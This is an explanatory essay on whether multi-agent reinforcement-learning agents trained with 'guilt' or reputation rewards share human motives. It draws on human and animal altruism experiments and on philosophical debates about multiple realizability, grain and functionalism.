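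There was also only one training run for each weight, so it is hard to tell whether the weight is what made agents with w = 1.118 closer to people than agents with w = 1. Another run with w = 1 might have given a somewhat different result.

Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the weight is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption, not a confirmed effect. They also note that they didn't use the brain measurements. They describe the game as a simplified version of the scanner task, without communication or delayed consequences, and limit their claims to settings that closely match the human experiment.

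### The same choices without guilt

More training runs and a more precise weight would not distinguish a penalty for a partner's loss from a penalty for the agent's own loss, because the two have the same average effect.

Suppose the lottery pays m + h or m − h with equal probability, so its average is m. Mehta and Shah calculate the average as the midpoint of the two payments, which implies equal odds, as in the human task. A player who gets the low payment falls h short of the average. The table compares Mehta and Shah's penalty with one that has the same weight but depends on the deciding agent's own shortfall.

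| Agent's payment | Partner's payment | Penalty for partner's shortfall | Penalty for own shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | 0 |
| High | Low | wh | 0 |
| Low | High | 0 | wh |
| Low | Low | wh | wh |
| Average | | wh/2 | wh/2 |

If the two players have separate draws, the four results are equally likely and both penalties average wh/2. If they share one draw, only the first and last results can occur, and the average is again wh/2. Either way, the lottery is worth m − wh/2 to the agent, which should choose it only if that exceeds the safe payment. In the simulation, h is typically about 15, so with a weight of 1.118 the lottery's average has to exceed the safe payment by about 8.4.

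An agent that cared only about its own losses would have the same threshold as the guilt-averse agent for every lottery. The two agents have the same best policy despite their different reward functions, so an observer could not tell from any number of choices in this game which reward an ideally trained agent had received. An agent that disliked lotteries with a wide spread could also have that threshold. A safe-choice rate of 45.9 per cent is therefore as much evidence of ordinary caution as of guilt.

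The Solo condition could separate these explanations. Someone who avoids lotteries only because a partner might lose has no reason to avoid them when playing alone, whereas someone who dislikes losing money is equally cautious in both conditions. In the scanner study, Gädeke and colleagues found no difference between people's choices in the two conditions (p = 0.82), so the safe-choice rate in the Solo condition was probably close to the 48.4 per cent in the Social condition.

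The first study supports guilt slightly more, since people chose the lottery somewhat more often when choosing for themselves alone than for both (p = 0.011). But another measure of caution, the extra average payment people needed to accept a lottery, did not differ between conditions in either study. Gädeke and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence of a difference.

The guilt penalty cannot affect an agent that plays alone, because it has no partner to fall short. Its reward is therefore the same as with w = 0, and agents trained with that reward chose safely only 10.1 per cent of the time. If Mehta and Shah had trained agents in both conditions, the agents would presumably have become far more cautious with a partner than alone, whereas people in the scanner hardly changed. The agents match people's rate of safe choices with a partner, the only condition the researchers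 compared, but would probably choose safely much less often than people when playing alone.

The participants may still have felt guilty. In the Social condition they were choosing for themselves as well as for their partner, which may have hidden a small effect of concern for the partner. The evidence of guilt comes from how they felt after a bad result, and people can regret a gamble without having been more careful beforehand. We should therefore not expect a weight taken from those feelings to explain how often people choose safely.

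Even the happiness ratings don't show which emotion people felt. Gädeke and colleagues never asked participants to name it, and they accept that it could have been shame, regret or disappointment. Shame is a serious alternative to guilt because the comparison between the Social and Partner conditions changes who was responsible for the partner's bad result but keeps the result the same. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) reports that responsibility had more effect on shame, while the amount of harm had more effect on guilt.

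### Matching a change instead of a rate

Hughes and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents in two conditions of Cleanup. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning record. The 120 human participants played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven games in each condition, and half started with the anonymous games.

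The agents had a reputation term in their reward:

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was much larger than the penalty for cleaning more. The formula resembles the 2018 inequity-aversion penalty, but it compares cleaning instead of apples. For agents, anonymity meant adding a lot of noise to the information about cleaning.

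| Group average per game | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Total score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking (1 = full rotation) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (1 = separate areas) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All four measures changed in the same direction in people and agents, but the levels are much less alike than they look. People's games lasted 2,000 steps and the agents' only 1,000, so agents spent about twice as much of their time cleaning, despite similar totals of 396 and 422. The two versions of the game also differed in how fast apples grew and waste built up, so any match or mismatch would have been hard to interpret if Hughes and colleagues had compared only the rates.

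Matching a change is stronger evidence than matching a rate for two reasons. First, a designer can usually reach a given rate by adjusting a single number. A guilt weight somewhere between 0.5 and 1, for example, would probably give a safe-choice rate of 30 per cent. But adjusting that number won't necessarily make agents respond to a new condition as people do. Second, factors that affect both conditions equally don't affect the difference between them. Some participants may have cleaned because they found the cleaning tool fun, but that would not explain why they cleaned less when anonymous.

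The change also counts against specific rival explanations, which a single cleaning rate could not do. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect agents with inequity aversion or Social Value Orientation, because those reward terms depend on how much others receive and not on who they are. They argue the same for agents that imitate the others' niceness or are rewarded for influence. They base these arguments on the formulas and did not train those agents in the two conditions.

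Reputation is not the only explanation left, however.

| Explanation | Should anonymity reduce cleaning? |
|---|---|
| Care for how the others do | No |
| Dislike of unequal rewards | No |
| Wish for a good reputation | Yes |
| Fear of fines | Yes, since it is harder to pick out a free-rider |
| Reciprocity towards individuals | Yes, since it is harder to tell who has cleaned |
| Keeping up with the others' work | Yes, since players cannot see how much the others have cleaned |

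Both people and agents could use fines. For people, the anonymous condition hid both who the others were and how much each had cleaned. The participants' own reports support reputation as the motive. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. These reports are useful evidence about the people, but there are no equivalent reports for the agents.

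Anonymity also left most of the cleaning in place, reducing people's cleaning by 15 per cent and the agents' by 29 per cent. The cause of the difference between conditions may not explain the 337 steps of cleaning that anonymous groups still did. Self-interest may explain some of that cleaning, since apples stop growing if the river gets dirty enough.

Nobody programmed the agents to take turns as people do, but Hughes and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the match than a shared motive. When a player leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, which is a reliable sign that someone else should go and clean. Dividing the river into territories is much harder to discover by trial and error. On this account, people and agents take turns because turn-taking is easy to learn in this game, whatever their motives.

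### What the agents' sensitivity to anonymity consists of

Anonymity corrupts the numbers that the agents' reputation term depends on, so the agents were bound to respond to it in some way. Training determined how much less they would clean. With people, the researchers changed what was on the screen but could not control how a motive would respond. Similar results are therefore more surprising in people than in agents.

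The human participants also changed their behaviour between conditions, which no individual agent had the chance to do. Hughes and colleagues trained one population of 120 agents for the identifiable condition and another for the anonymous one, then tested each only in its own condition. The people showed no significant improvement between the first and last games of either condition, so they seem to have been sensitive to being identified before they started playing. The study does not show whether an agent trained in the identifiable condition would clean less if the others became anonymous. This would be an important test, because a motive is supposed to explain an individual's behaviour across situations.

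The reputation term also leaves out other people's opinions. A person who cares about reputation wants others to see the good they do. The agent's penalty depends on how its work compares with the others' work, and it would be the same if the others could not see the agent. Hughes and colleagues base the term on competitive altruism, a theory in which people try to appear more generous than their peers, but the formula contains only the comparison, so "keeping up with the group" describes it at least as well as "reputation" does.

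An experiment could distinguish the two descriptions by letting one player see how much everyone else cleaned while hiding that player's actions from the others. Someone who cleaned only for reputation would then clean less, whereas someone keeping up with the group would carry on as before. The agent's reward would not change, so it would have no reason to clean less unless the others began to treat it differently.

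By the end of training, the inequity-aversion term was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues think it mainly helped the group learn how useful cleaning is. If so, comparing rewards with others may play little part in what a trained agent does.

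## How have psychologists separated motives that produce the same act?

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people ever help others for the others' sake, and psychologists have run experiments on the question for about four decades. Animal researchers have had similar disputes about monkeys that refuse food, dogs that look guilty and rats that free other rats. In each case several motives could explain the same act, and nobody can look up the reward function of a person or an animal, so the researchers changed the situation until the motives led to different acts.

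### Two meanings of altruism

Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the fitness of the organism performing it and increases the fitness of another. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism will have. This definition depends only on the act's effects, so even an organism without a mind can be altruistic.

Philosophers and psychologists usually call an act altruistic if the person acts on an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A desire is ultimate if the person does not have it merely as a means to something else (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to hospital. Her act is altruistic if his recovery is her ultimate aim, and egoistic if she wants him to recover only so that he will go on feeding her cat.

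The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that neither evolutionary nor psychological altruism implies the other. A mother bear that defends her cubs usually increases her own fitness, because the cubs are her descendants, so biologists would not count the act as altruistic. She would still be a psychological altruist if she wanted the cubs to be safe for their own sake.

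The opposite combination is easy to produce in a simulation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with evolved rewards, an agent that cleaned among randomly chosen partners lost apples, and therefore fitness, while its partners gained apples. This is altruism in the biologists' sense, which depends on effects on fitness rather than on what the agent's network computes.

Some philosophers also consider where a desire came from. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argued in 2019 that a desire for another's well-being is altruistic even if someone acquired it because it brought them rewards, though they call this "non-classical" altruism. By that standard, training on reward would not rule out altruism in an agent, but the agent would need something that works like an ultimate desire for the others' good. Cleaning a river is not enough to show that it has such a desire.

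### Elaine and the electric shocks

The social psychologist Daniel Batson proposed that empathy produces altruistic motivation. By empathy he meant feeling sympathetic or tender towards someone who is suffering, rather than feeling alarmed or upset oneself. The main egoistic alternative was that people help in order to end their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. Either motive would lead a person to help, but a person who only wants relief can also get it by walking away, which does nothing for the sufferer.

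In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson's team asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The students thought they were watching her live, but Elaine was working with the researchers and the video was a recording. After her second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

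The team told some students that if they refused, they could leave, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very similar to the student's own or very different. The similar answers were meant to increase empathy. The table shows how many students agreed to take the shocks.

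| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly refused to help if they could leave, as people seeking relief would, while those with more empathy mostly agreed whether or not they could leave, as Batson had predicted for people who cared about Elaine. Each group had only about 11 students, so one student's decision could change a group's percentage by 9 points, but his team found the same pattern in further experiments with a different person in need and a different way to escape.

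However, when the team described the shocks in one experiment as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who reported a lot of empathy tended to refuse to take Elaine's place if they could leave. The team had expected this, since a person can care about Elaine and care even more about avoiding pain. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the altruism hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any refusal to a stronger wish to avoid pain.

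### How egoists replied

Leaving the room might not end the discomfort, because a student who felt close to Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her. Helping would then be the only way to get relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the sufferer out of their minds. Participants who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to forget easily.

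People might also help because they fear what others will think. In a 1986 experiment, Batson and his colleagues gave students notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and later asked how much time they would spend with her. Some students believed nobody would know if they declined, while others knew Janet and the experimenter would find out. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time in both conditions.

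Secrecy mattered more in the 2025 reputation study, where groups of people cleaned the river less when they were anonymous. The results are compatible, since someone who would help Janet in secret could also care about their reputation with the group. But they suggest that the motive for helping in one experiment may be a poor guide to the motive in another.

Someone might also help Janet for a subtler egoistic reason, the pleasure of seeing her cheer up. In two of the three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), participants were told that the chance of good news about a person in need was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and could choose whether to hear an update. People who wanted to share in the good news should have been keenest to hear the update when good news was likely, but the results did not fit this explanation in any of the three experiments.

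Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help when they feel at one with the other person, which would blur the line between helping another and helping oneself. They measured this feeling by asking participants to choose between pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how readily they would say "we". Doris and colleagues object that neither question shows that participants believed they and the other were literally the same person. A woman who feels close to Elaine still knows that Elaine is the one getting the shocks, so helping her is different from saving for one's own old age.

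Batson tentatively concluded that altruism was the only explanation left. His conclusion depends on a complete list of alternatives, and Doris and colleagues point out several that nobody has properly tested. A student who seals her answer in an envelope may still believe that God knows what it says. Or she may help because she wants to obey a social norm, which is neither an egoistic nor an altruistic desire.

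In 2015, Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett raised another possibility, that some helping is habitual. People may repeat an act that was rewarded in the past even after the rewards stop, with no ultimate desire behind it. Of the explanations in this debate, habit most easily fits an agent that no longer learns after training.

The basic effect seems robust. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed in a preregistered study of 680 people that empathy makes people more likely to help. But this result links a feeling to an act, so it supports Batson's claim about the motive only in combination with the experiments that separated the alternative motives.

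### Monkeys that refused cucumber

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment with five capuchin monkeys. A monkey could exchange a token for a piece of cucumber. If its partner got a grape for the same exchange, the monkey often became less willing to trade, and some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal interpreted this as disadvantageous inequity aversion, a dislike of getting less than others, which the 2018 "envy" term imitates.

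A monkey that refuses cucumber after seeing a partner get a grape might be averse to inequity, or it might be disappointed because it hoped to get the grape itself. To separate these motives, researchers can show the monkey a grape without giving it to a partner, for example by putting it in an empty cage. A disappointed monkey should refuse the cucumber equally often in both cases, while a monkey that objects to unequal treatment should refuse it more often when a partner gets the grape.

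Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows their estimates converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the change did not affect the odds of a refusal, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled them.

| Comparison | Animals | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
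|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 302 | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food | 302 | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 244 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |
| The same comparison, capuchins only | 30 | 1.39 | 0.86 to 2.29 |

The third row separates the motives most directly. When better food was already visible, giving it to a partner had no further effect on refusals, on average. Disappointment therefore explains the refusals at least as well as a dislike of inequality does. Researchers using equivalent procedures with people did find that comparison with a partner had an effect, so the method can detect one.

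The result is less decisive for capuchins. With only 30 animals in the comparison, the data are compatible with no effect and with one that doubles the odds of refusal. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed the capuchin studies and found mixed evidence. Ritov and colleagues note that they excluded other kinds of experiment, including those with dogs, and that they planned only the analysis in the first row before collecting the data. They could not get data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion.

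### Dogs that look guilty

Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something forbidden, sometimes before they have discovered what it did. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, filmed 14 dogs to find out what causes the look. An owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. The dog then either ate the treat or couldn't because the experimenter had taken it away. When the owner came back, they either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly.

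If guilt caused the look, the look should have depended on whether the dog had eaten the treat. Instead, dogs showed more of it when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had eaten the treat. Among scolded dogs, the look was stronger in those that had not. Horowitz concluded that the look was probably a fearful response to scolding.

This left open whether dogs look guilty before anyone scolds them, as owners claim. In *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action...?*, Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) tested 96 dogs. Each owner only watched their dog for ten seconds, then judged whether it had eaten the food. In half the cases, the experimenter had put food back before the owner returned, to test whether the missing food made dogs look guilty.

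| Owners who said the dog had eaten the food | Food back in place | Food missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten it | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter had removed it | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

Altogether, 26 of 48 owners accused a dog that had eaten the food, and 26 of 48 accused a dog that had not. The owners were right 48 times out of 96, the average expected from tossing a coin.

In an earlier study from 2012, owners had done better than chance, but many had already seen how their dog behaved in a practice trial. Ostojić and colleagues also caution that in their own experiment, the presence of a stranger may have made the dogs forget the command. Their result and Horowitz's show that owners cannot reliably infer guilt from the look, not that dogs never feel it.

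### Rats that opened a door

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put one rat in a narrow restrainer and left its cagemate free to open the door. Over repeated sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it. In another test, a second restrainer contained chocolate. According to *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, a 2018 review, the free rats typically opened both restrainers and shared the chocolate. Bartal and colleagues attributed the behaviour to empathy.

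Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the free rats may simply have wanted company. Researchers can test this by having the trapped rat come out into a separate enclosure that the free rat cannot reach. A rat that wants company then gains nothing by opening the door, but a rat that wants to end its cagemate's distress has as much reason to open it as before.

The order of the tests matters, because a rat that first learns to open the door when this brings it company may keep opening it out of habit when it no longer does. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) found that after a series of trials with a trapped rat, free rats went on opening the restrainer when it was empty.

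In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening response*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open a restrainer's door before the test. The rats opened it sooner and more often when the restrainer held a cagemate than when it was empty. Habit and curiosity about the door cannot fully explain this difference, but either empathy or a wish for company can. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019) gives another explanation, for mice, in its title.

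In an older experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food stopped pressing it when it also gave a shock to a rat beside them. The rat at the lever may have cared about its neighbour, or it may have found the neighbour's reaction unpleasant and wanted it to stop. Batson solved the same problem by letting students leave, and giving the rat another way to get away from its neighbour would help to tell these motives apart.

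### Which explanation deserves the benefit of the doubt?

In 1894, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, researchers would favor fear of scolding over guilt as an explanation in dogs, and disappointment over a sense of fairness in capuchins. Ritov and colleagues point out that disappointment also demands less of the monkey, because objecting to unequal treatment requires it to track and compare what both animals get.

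The canon protects researchers from reading too much into an animal's behaviour, but it can also make them overlook mental traits the animal has. De Waal called this error "anthropodenial", the refusal to recognise human-like traits in animals that may have them. He argued that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are also similar, since otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

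This argument depends on shared ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees inherited their brains from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago, so a mechanism in one species is likely to exist in the other unless it has changed since. Chimpanzees sometimes help others without prompting, and so do 18-month-old children, who will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped. Doris and colleagues report this as some evidence that the desire to help is old, though the studies of chimpanzees and children ruled out far fewer selfish explanations than Batson's did.

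The argument from shared ancestry can extend to more distant relatives. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, cites reports that rats and humans have similar brain circuits for empathy and that both favour familiar individuals. Capuchins are fellow primates whose protests look like human indignation, but pooled experiments give no clear sign that they object when a partner is treated better. Ritov and colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved this objection because they depended so heavily on cooperation. Shared ancestry is therefore a reason to take a shared motive seriously, but the motive still has to be tested.

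Neither the parts of a trained network nor their arrangement descend from a brain, and the network of an agent in Cleanup typically starts with random weights. Hughes and colleagues took their "guilt" formula from a model of people, but that model describes people's choices, not the mechanism behind them. If the network came to work like a human brain, the likeness would have to come from its design, its training or the problem it had to solve. De Waal's argument from shared ancestry gives no reason to expect this likeness in advance.

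The argument does work between some agents. If researchers discovered why one of the agents evolved by Wang and colleagues cleaned the river, they could reasonably expect a new copy of it to clean for the same reason.

### An orchard beside the river

The tests on Batson's students, the capuchins and the dogs all used situations in which the rival motives predict different acts. Researchers could do the same with a single "guilty" agent that regularly cleans the river in Cleanup. In the usual game, it may clean to keep its own apples growing, to avoid being ahead of the others, or because it has learned to clean whenever it sees waste.

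A test of the agent needs an equivalent of the open door. Suppose the researchers freeze the agent's policy and add a small orchard that only it can enter, where apples grow no matter how dirty the river is. The other four players follow a script and never clean. The researchers also control whether those players have eaten less or more than the agent.

| Situation | Keeps its own apples growing | Avoids being ahead | Cleans whenever it sees waste |
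|---|---|---|---|
| No orchard, others behind | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| Orchard, others behind | Does not clean | Cleans | Cleans |
| Orchard, others ahead | Does not clean | Does not clean | Cleans |

An agent that aims to feed the others would probably act like one that aims to avoid being ahead, so telling them apart would take another test, such as the button that destroys apples.

Batson's team could tell students that they were free to leave, but the agent has to learn what an orchard is. It could practise in one alone before the test, with no river and no other players, much as Blystad and colleagues' rats learned to open the door before they met a trapped cagemate. Researchers would then have to check that the agent still cleaned the river in the usual game, because further training can erase what a network has learned.

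They should also vary how many apples the orchard produces. A very rich orchard might keep the agent away from the river even if it tended to avoid being ahead, just as the painful shocks may have outweighed the students' concern for Elaine.

The agent is easier to study than a person in one respect, because researchers can put the same frozen agent through every situation hundreds of times. Each student could face Elaine only once, so Batson had to compare different people. Repeated tests would give a precise picture of one agent, but researchers would have to test agents from separate training runs to learn whether the "guilt" penalty usually produces agents like it.

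## Can the same motive run on a different mechanism?

Suppose an agent behaved just as a guilty person would in the orchard test and every other test anyone could devise. It would still have no neurons, hormones or racing heart. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such differences matter, usually with pain as their example.

### Octopuses and money

Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different mechanisms can produce the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam used it in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) to argue against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were right, a person, a reptile and an octopus in pain would have to share a physical state that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Supporters of the theory wanted it to cover every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute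 it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one, such as hunger, which might have different physical bases in mammals and octopuses.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by how a creature's inputs, internal states and actions are connected. His model was a table that gives the probability of each next state and each action for every combination of internal state and sensory input. Anything that follows the table qualifies, whatever it is made of. For pain, he suggested that a creature needs sensors for damage to its body, a ranking of outcomes that places signals from those sensors very low, and an ability to learn from experience. A policy trained on the game Cleanup would fail the last condition if its weights were frozen and it had no memory, so a functional standard can be hard to meet even if it doesn't require neurons.

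In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor applied the argument to whole sciences. Gresham's law in economics, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good", is about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signatures on cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but physics has no category that covers them all, so an economist who used only physical categories would lose the law. Fodor thought psychology probably stood in the same relation to neurology, and that machines could have psychological states without neurological ones.

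If guilt is like money in this respect, some interesting generalisations about guilt should hold for both people and agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Colin Klein doubted that categories spanning different mechanisms are much use. Few discoveries about brittle steel, for example, also hold for brittle glass. Guilt might be like brittleness, or it might be like temperature, which is physically different in a gas, a solid and a vacuum. Physicists use a single concept of temperature because the same laws of heat apply in all three.

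### Which differences matter?

John Bickle argued in 2003 that species differ greatly in their brain regions and circuits but much less in the molecules inside their neurons. In fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, the same chain of molecules helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones. When experimenters altered a single protein in this chain, the animals kept their short-term memory but could not form long-term memories. Bickle expects to find more shared mechanisms like this one, because evolution rarely changes molecules that cells depend on.

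Kenneth Aizawa replied that the proteins also vary between species, so the same dispute arises about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* still describes memory as "probably multiply realizable". Bickle expects animals to share a mechanism because of their common ancestry, which an artificial agent lacks. If he is right, though, animals may be poor examples of one mental state with several mechanisms, and the case for multiple realizability would depend more on machines that nobody has built.

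Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that mechanisms vary, but ask whether the variation is relevant. Shapiro's example was a pair of corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. The difference in metal doesn't affect how they pull a cork, so they are not two ways of doing the job. He argued that if two mechanisms share most of the properties that matter for a function, they are not really different mechanisms. If they share few, hardly any laws will be true of both, and those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

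In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro say that real cases of the same function running on different mechanisms must be "differently the same". Two systems must perform the function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to performing it. They use this standard to reject a favourite example, in which researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but worse than normal ferrets, so the function had changed along with the mechanism. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that this standard may exclude too much, because biologists are interested in how living systems keep a function going when their parts change.

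The standard is still useful for agents. Copying a trained network from one type of chip to another is like changing the metal of a corkscrew. Suppose instead that two networks clean the river at the same moments, one because the other agents have fallen behind and one because it detects waste. They have different functions that overlap in the usual game, not one function with two mechanisms, because they would act differently in the orchard once the other agents got ahead.

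A better example of the same motive running on different mechanisms would be a person who can tell from faces who has gone hungry and an agent that can tell from a list of rewards, if both then responded to the hungry player in the same way across many situations.

### Possible guilt and actual guilt

If multiple realizability is true, anyone who says that running on silicon prevents an agent from feeling guilt has to explain what guilt requires that silicon can't provide.

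Even if guilt could run on silicon, it doesn't follow that an agent that cleans the river probably has it. Multiple realizability concerns the different mechanisms that can produce a state two creatures share, and whether the agent shares the state is the point in dispute. Putnam could start from octopuses because he was already certain that they feel pain. Similarly, Fodor's claim that equivalent machines could be made of practically anything applies only to machines whose psychology is already equivalent.

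Polger and Shapiro argue in *Evidence and Modality* that claims about what is possible also need evidence. If there is little sign that mental states actually have several mechanisms, they argue, it should be harder to show that such states could have them. A review of their book *The Multiple Realization Book* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their remark that "stories about Commander Data", the android in *Star Trek*, "are not data".

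Putnam called it a truism that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. For learning agents, even the inference to similar functional organisation is unreliable if designers adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right, because it would then look right whether or not the organisation was similar.

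### Guilt at three grains

Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, asks whether fish swim. They do if swimming means propelling oneself through water, but not if it means doing exactly what people do in a pool, and choosing between these definitions teaches us nothing about fish.

This is the problem of grain, meaning how finely one describes the things one compares. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that defenders of multiple realizability describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. An octopus and a person then count as sharing the same hunger because both look for food, while any small difference between their neurons counts as a different mechanism. They argued that species turn out to share mechanisms as well as mental states when both are described at the same grain.

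| Grain | What guilt is | Who or what has it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | A loss of reward when ahead of others | Many people, and the 2018 penalty |
| Middle | A bad state that starts with having wronged someone, stays tied to that act and eases with making amends | People, and possibly other systems with the right organisation |
| Fine | The middle description, plus bodily arousal and activity in particular brain circuits | People, and perhaps other mammals |

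Described coarsely, the motive is that an agent loses more the further ahead of others it is. This description fits both a person who dislikes having more than others and a one-line formula. It also fits a taxpayer who owes a larger share of a larger income, although the tax is not a form of guilt. We can infer from it that learning will tend to close gaps if there is an easy enough way to do it, but not whether the learner will feed the others or destroy its own apples.

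The middle-grain description predicts much more. Someone in this state should want to make amends even if the person they wronged is richer than they are, and should not get relief from burning their own money. They should also treat the person they wronged differently from an equally poor stranger. The 2018 formula does not fit this description because it ignores who did what. A trained network might fit, and if it did, these predictions would apply to it even though it has no neurons, but predictions about blushing, sleep or the effects of a sedative would not.

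With a **fine-grained** definition of guilt, researchers can infer how a drug or an injury might change it, and may be able to study it in another mammal. No agent has guilt under this definition, but only because the definition requires a body. It could also exclude some people. After damage, human brains can reorganise so that different tissue takes over a function, which Ronald Endicott used as evidence for multiple realizability. If the definition named the damaged tissue, a woman who had recovered from a stroke and felt bad about forgetting her sister's birthday would not count as feeling guilty.

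Arguments go wrong when the premise and the conclusion describe the agent at different levels of detail. A researcher might show that an agent loses reward when it is ahead of others, then expect it to make amends to anyone it has harmed. A sceptic might point out that the agent has no heart or brain tissue, then conclude that nothing in it plays the role of guilt. Both would need a further argument about the middle level, which is also the natural place to look for a shared motivational structure.

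### Prediction, causal role or biology

According to Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. An example that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used to argue against reducing psychology to neuroscience also shows the appeal of this view. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. An observer who tracked only nerves and muscles would miss the general rule, because people can learn the number and notice a crash in many physically different ways.

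If attributing guilt to an agent predicted its behaviour this well, even in games designed long after its training, a follower of Dennett could reasonably doubt that there was anything more to discover about its motive. People attribute guilt to their friends without inspecting their brains. But attributing guilt to the agent is justified only if it predicts behaviour better than a simpler rule, such as "cleans whenever it sees waste".

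The description of the behaviour must also be neutral about motive. Saying that an agent "makes amends" at the river already attributes a motive to it. Block points out that the same motions could be throwing or "a dance to get the ants off", depending on their mental cause.

Functionalists hold that to have a motive, a system must have a state with the right causes and effects inside it. Putnam imagined two animals that behave identically because their motor nerves have been cut. Only one has working pain fibres, and only that one feels pain. Functionalism can explain this difference, and it also allows that creatures made of other materials could feel pain. To find guilt in an agent, a functionalist would look for a state caused by harming someone, sustained by memory and relieved by making amends. But it is hard to decide which causes and effects are essential, and this brings back the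 problem of grain.

Others hold that two creatures can share a motive only if they share a biological mechanism. Neuroscientists have learned about human vision by studying macaques, and Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle argued that this success would be hard to explain if each species' mental life depended on a different mechanism. A shared mechanism also supports predictions about drugs, fatigue and injury, which a shared causal role may not. And someone who thinks guilt is essentially a feeling may doubt that anything without a living body can have it, and no list of causes and effects will remove that doubt. However, defenders of this view have to say which part of the biology is essential, and why. Otherwise the requirement would rule out guilt in an alien with a different biology, even if it remembered a broken promise for years and travelled a long way to apologise.

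### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument against judging minds by behaviour alone is about intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine for conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in that time in which the machine's side makes sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works like this:

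1. The person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything, but Block argues that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

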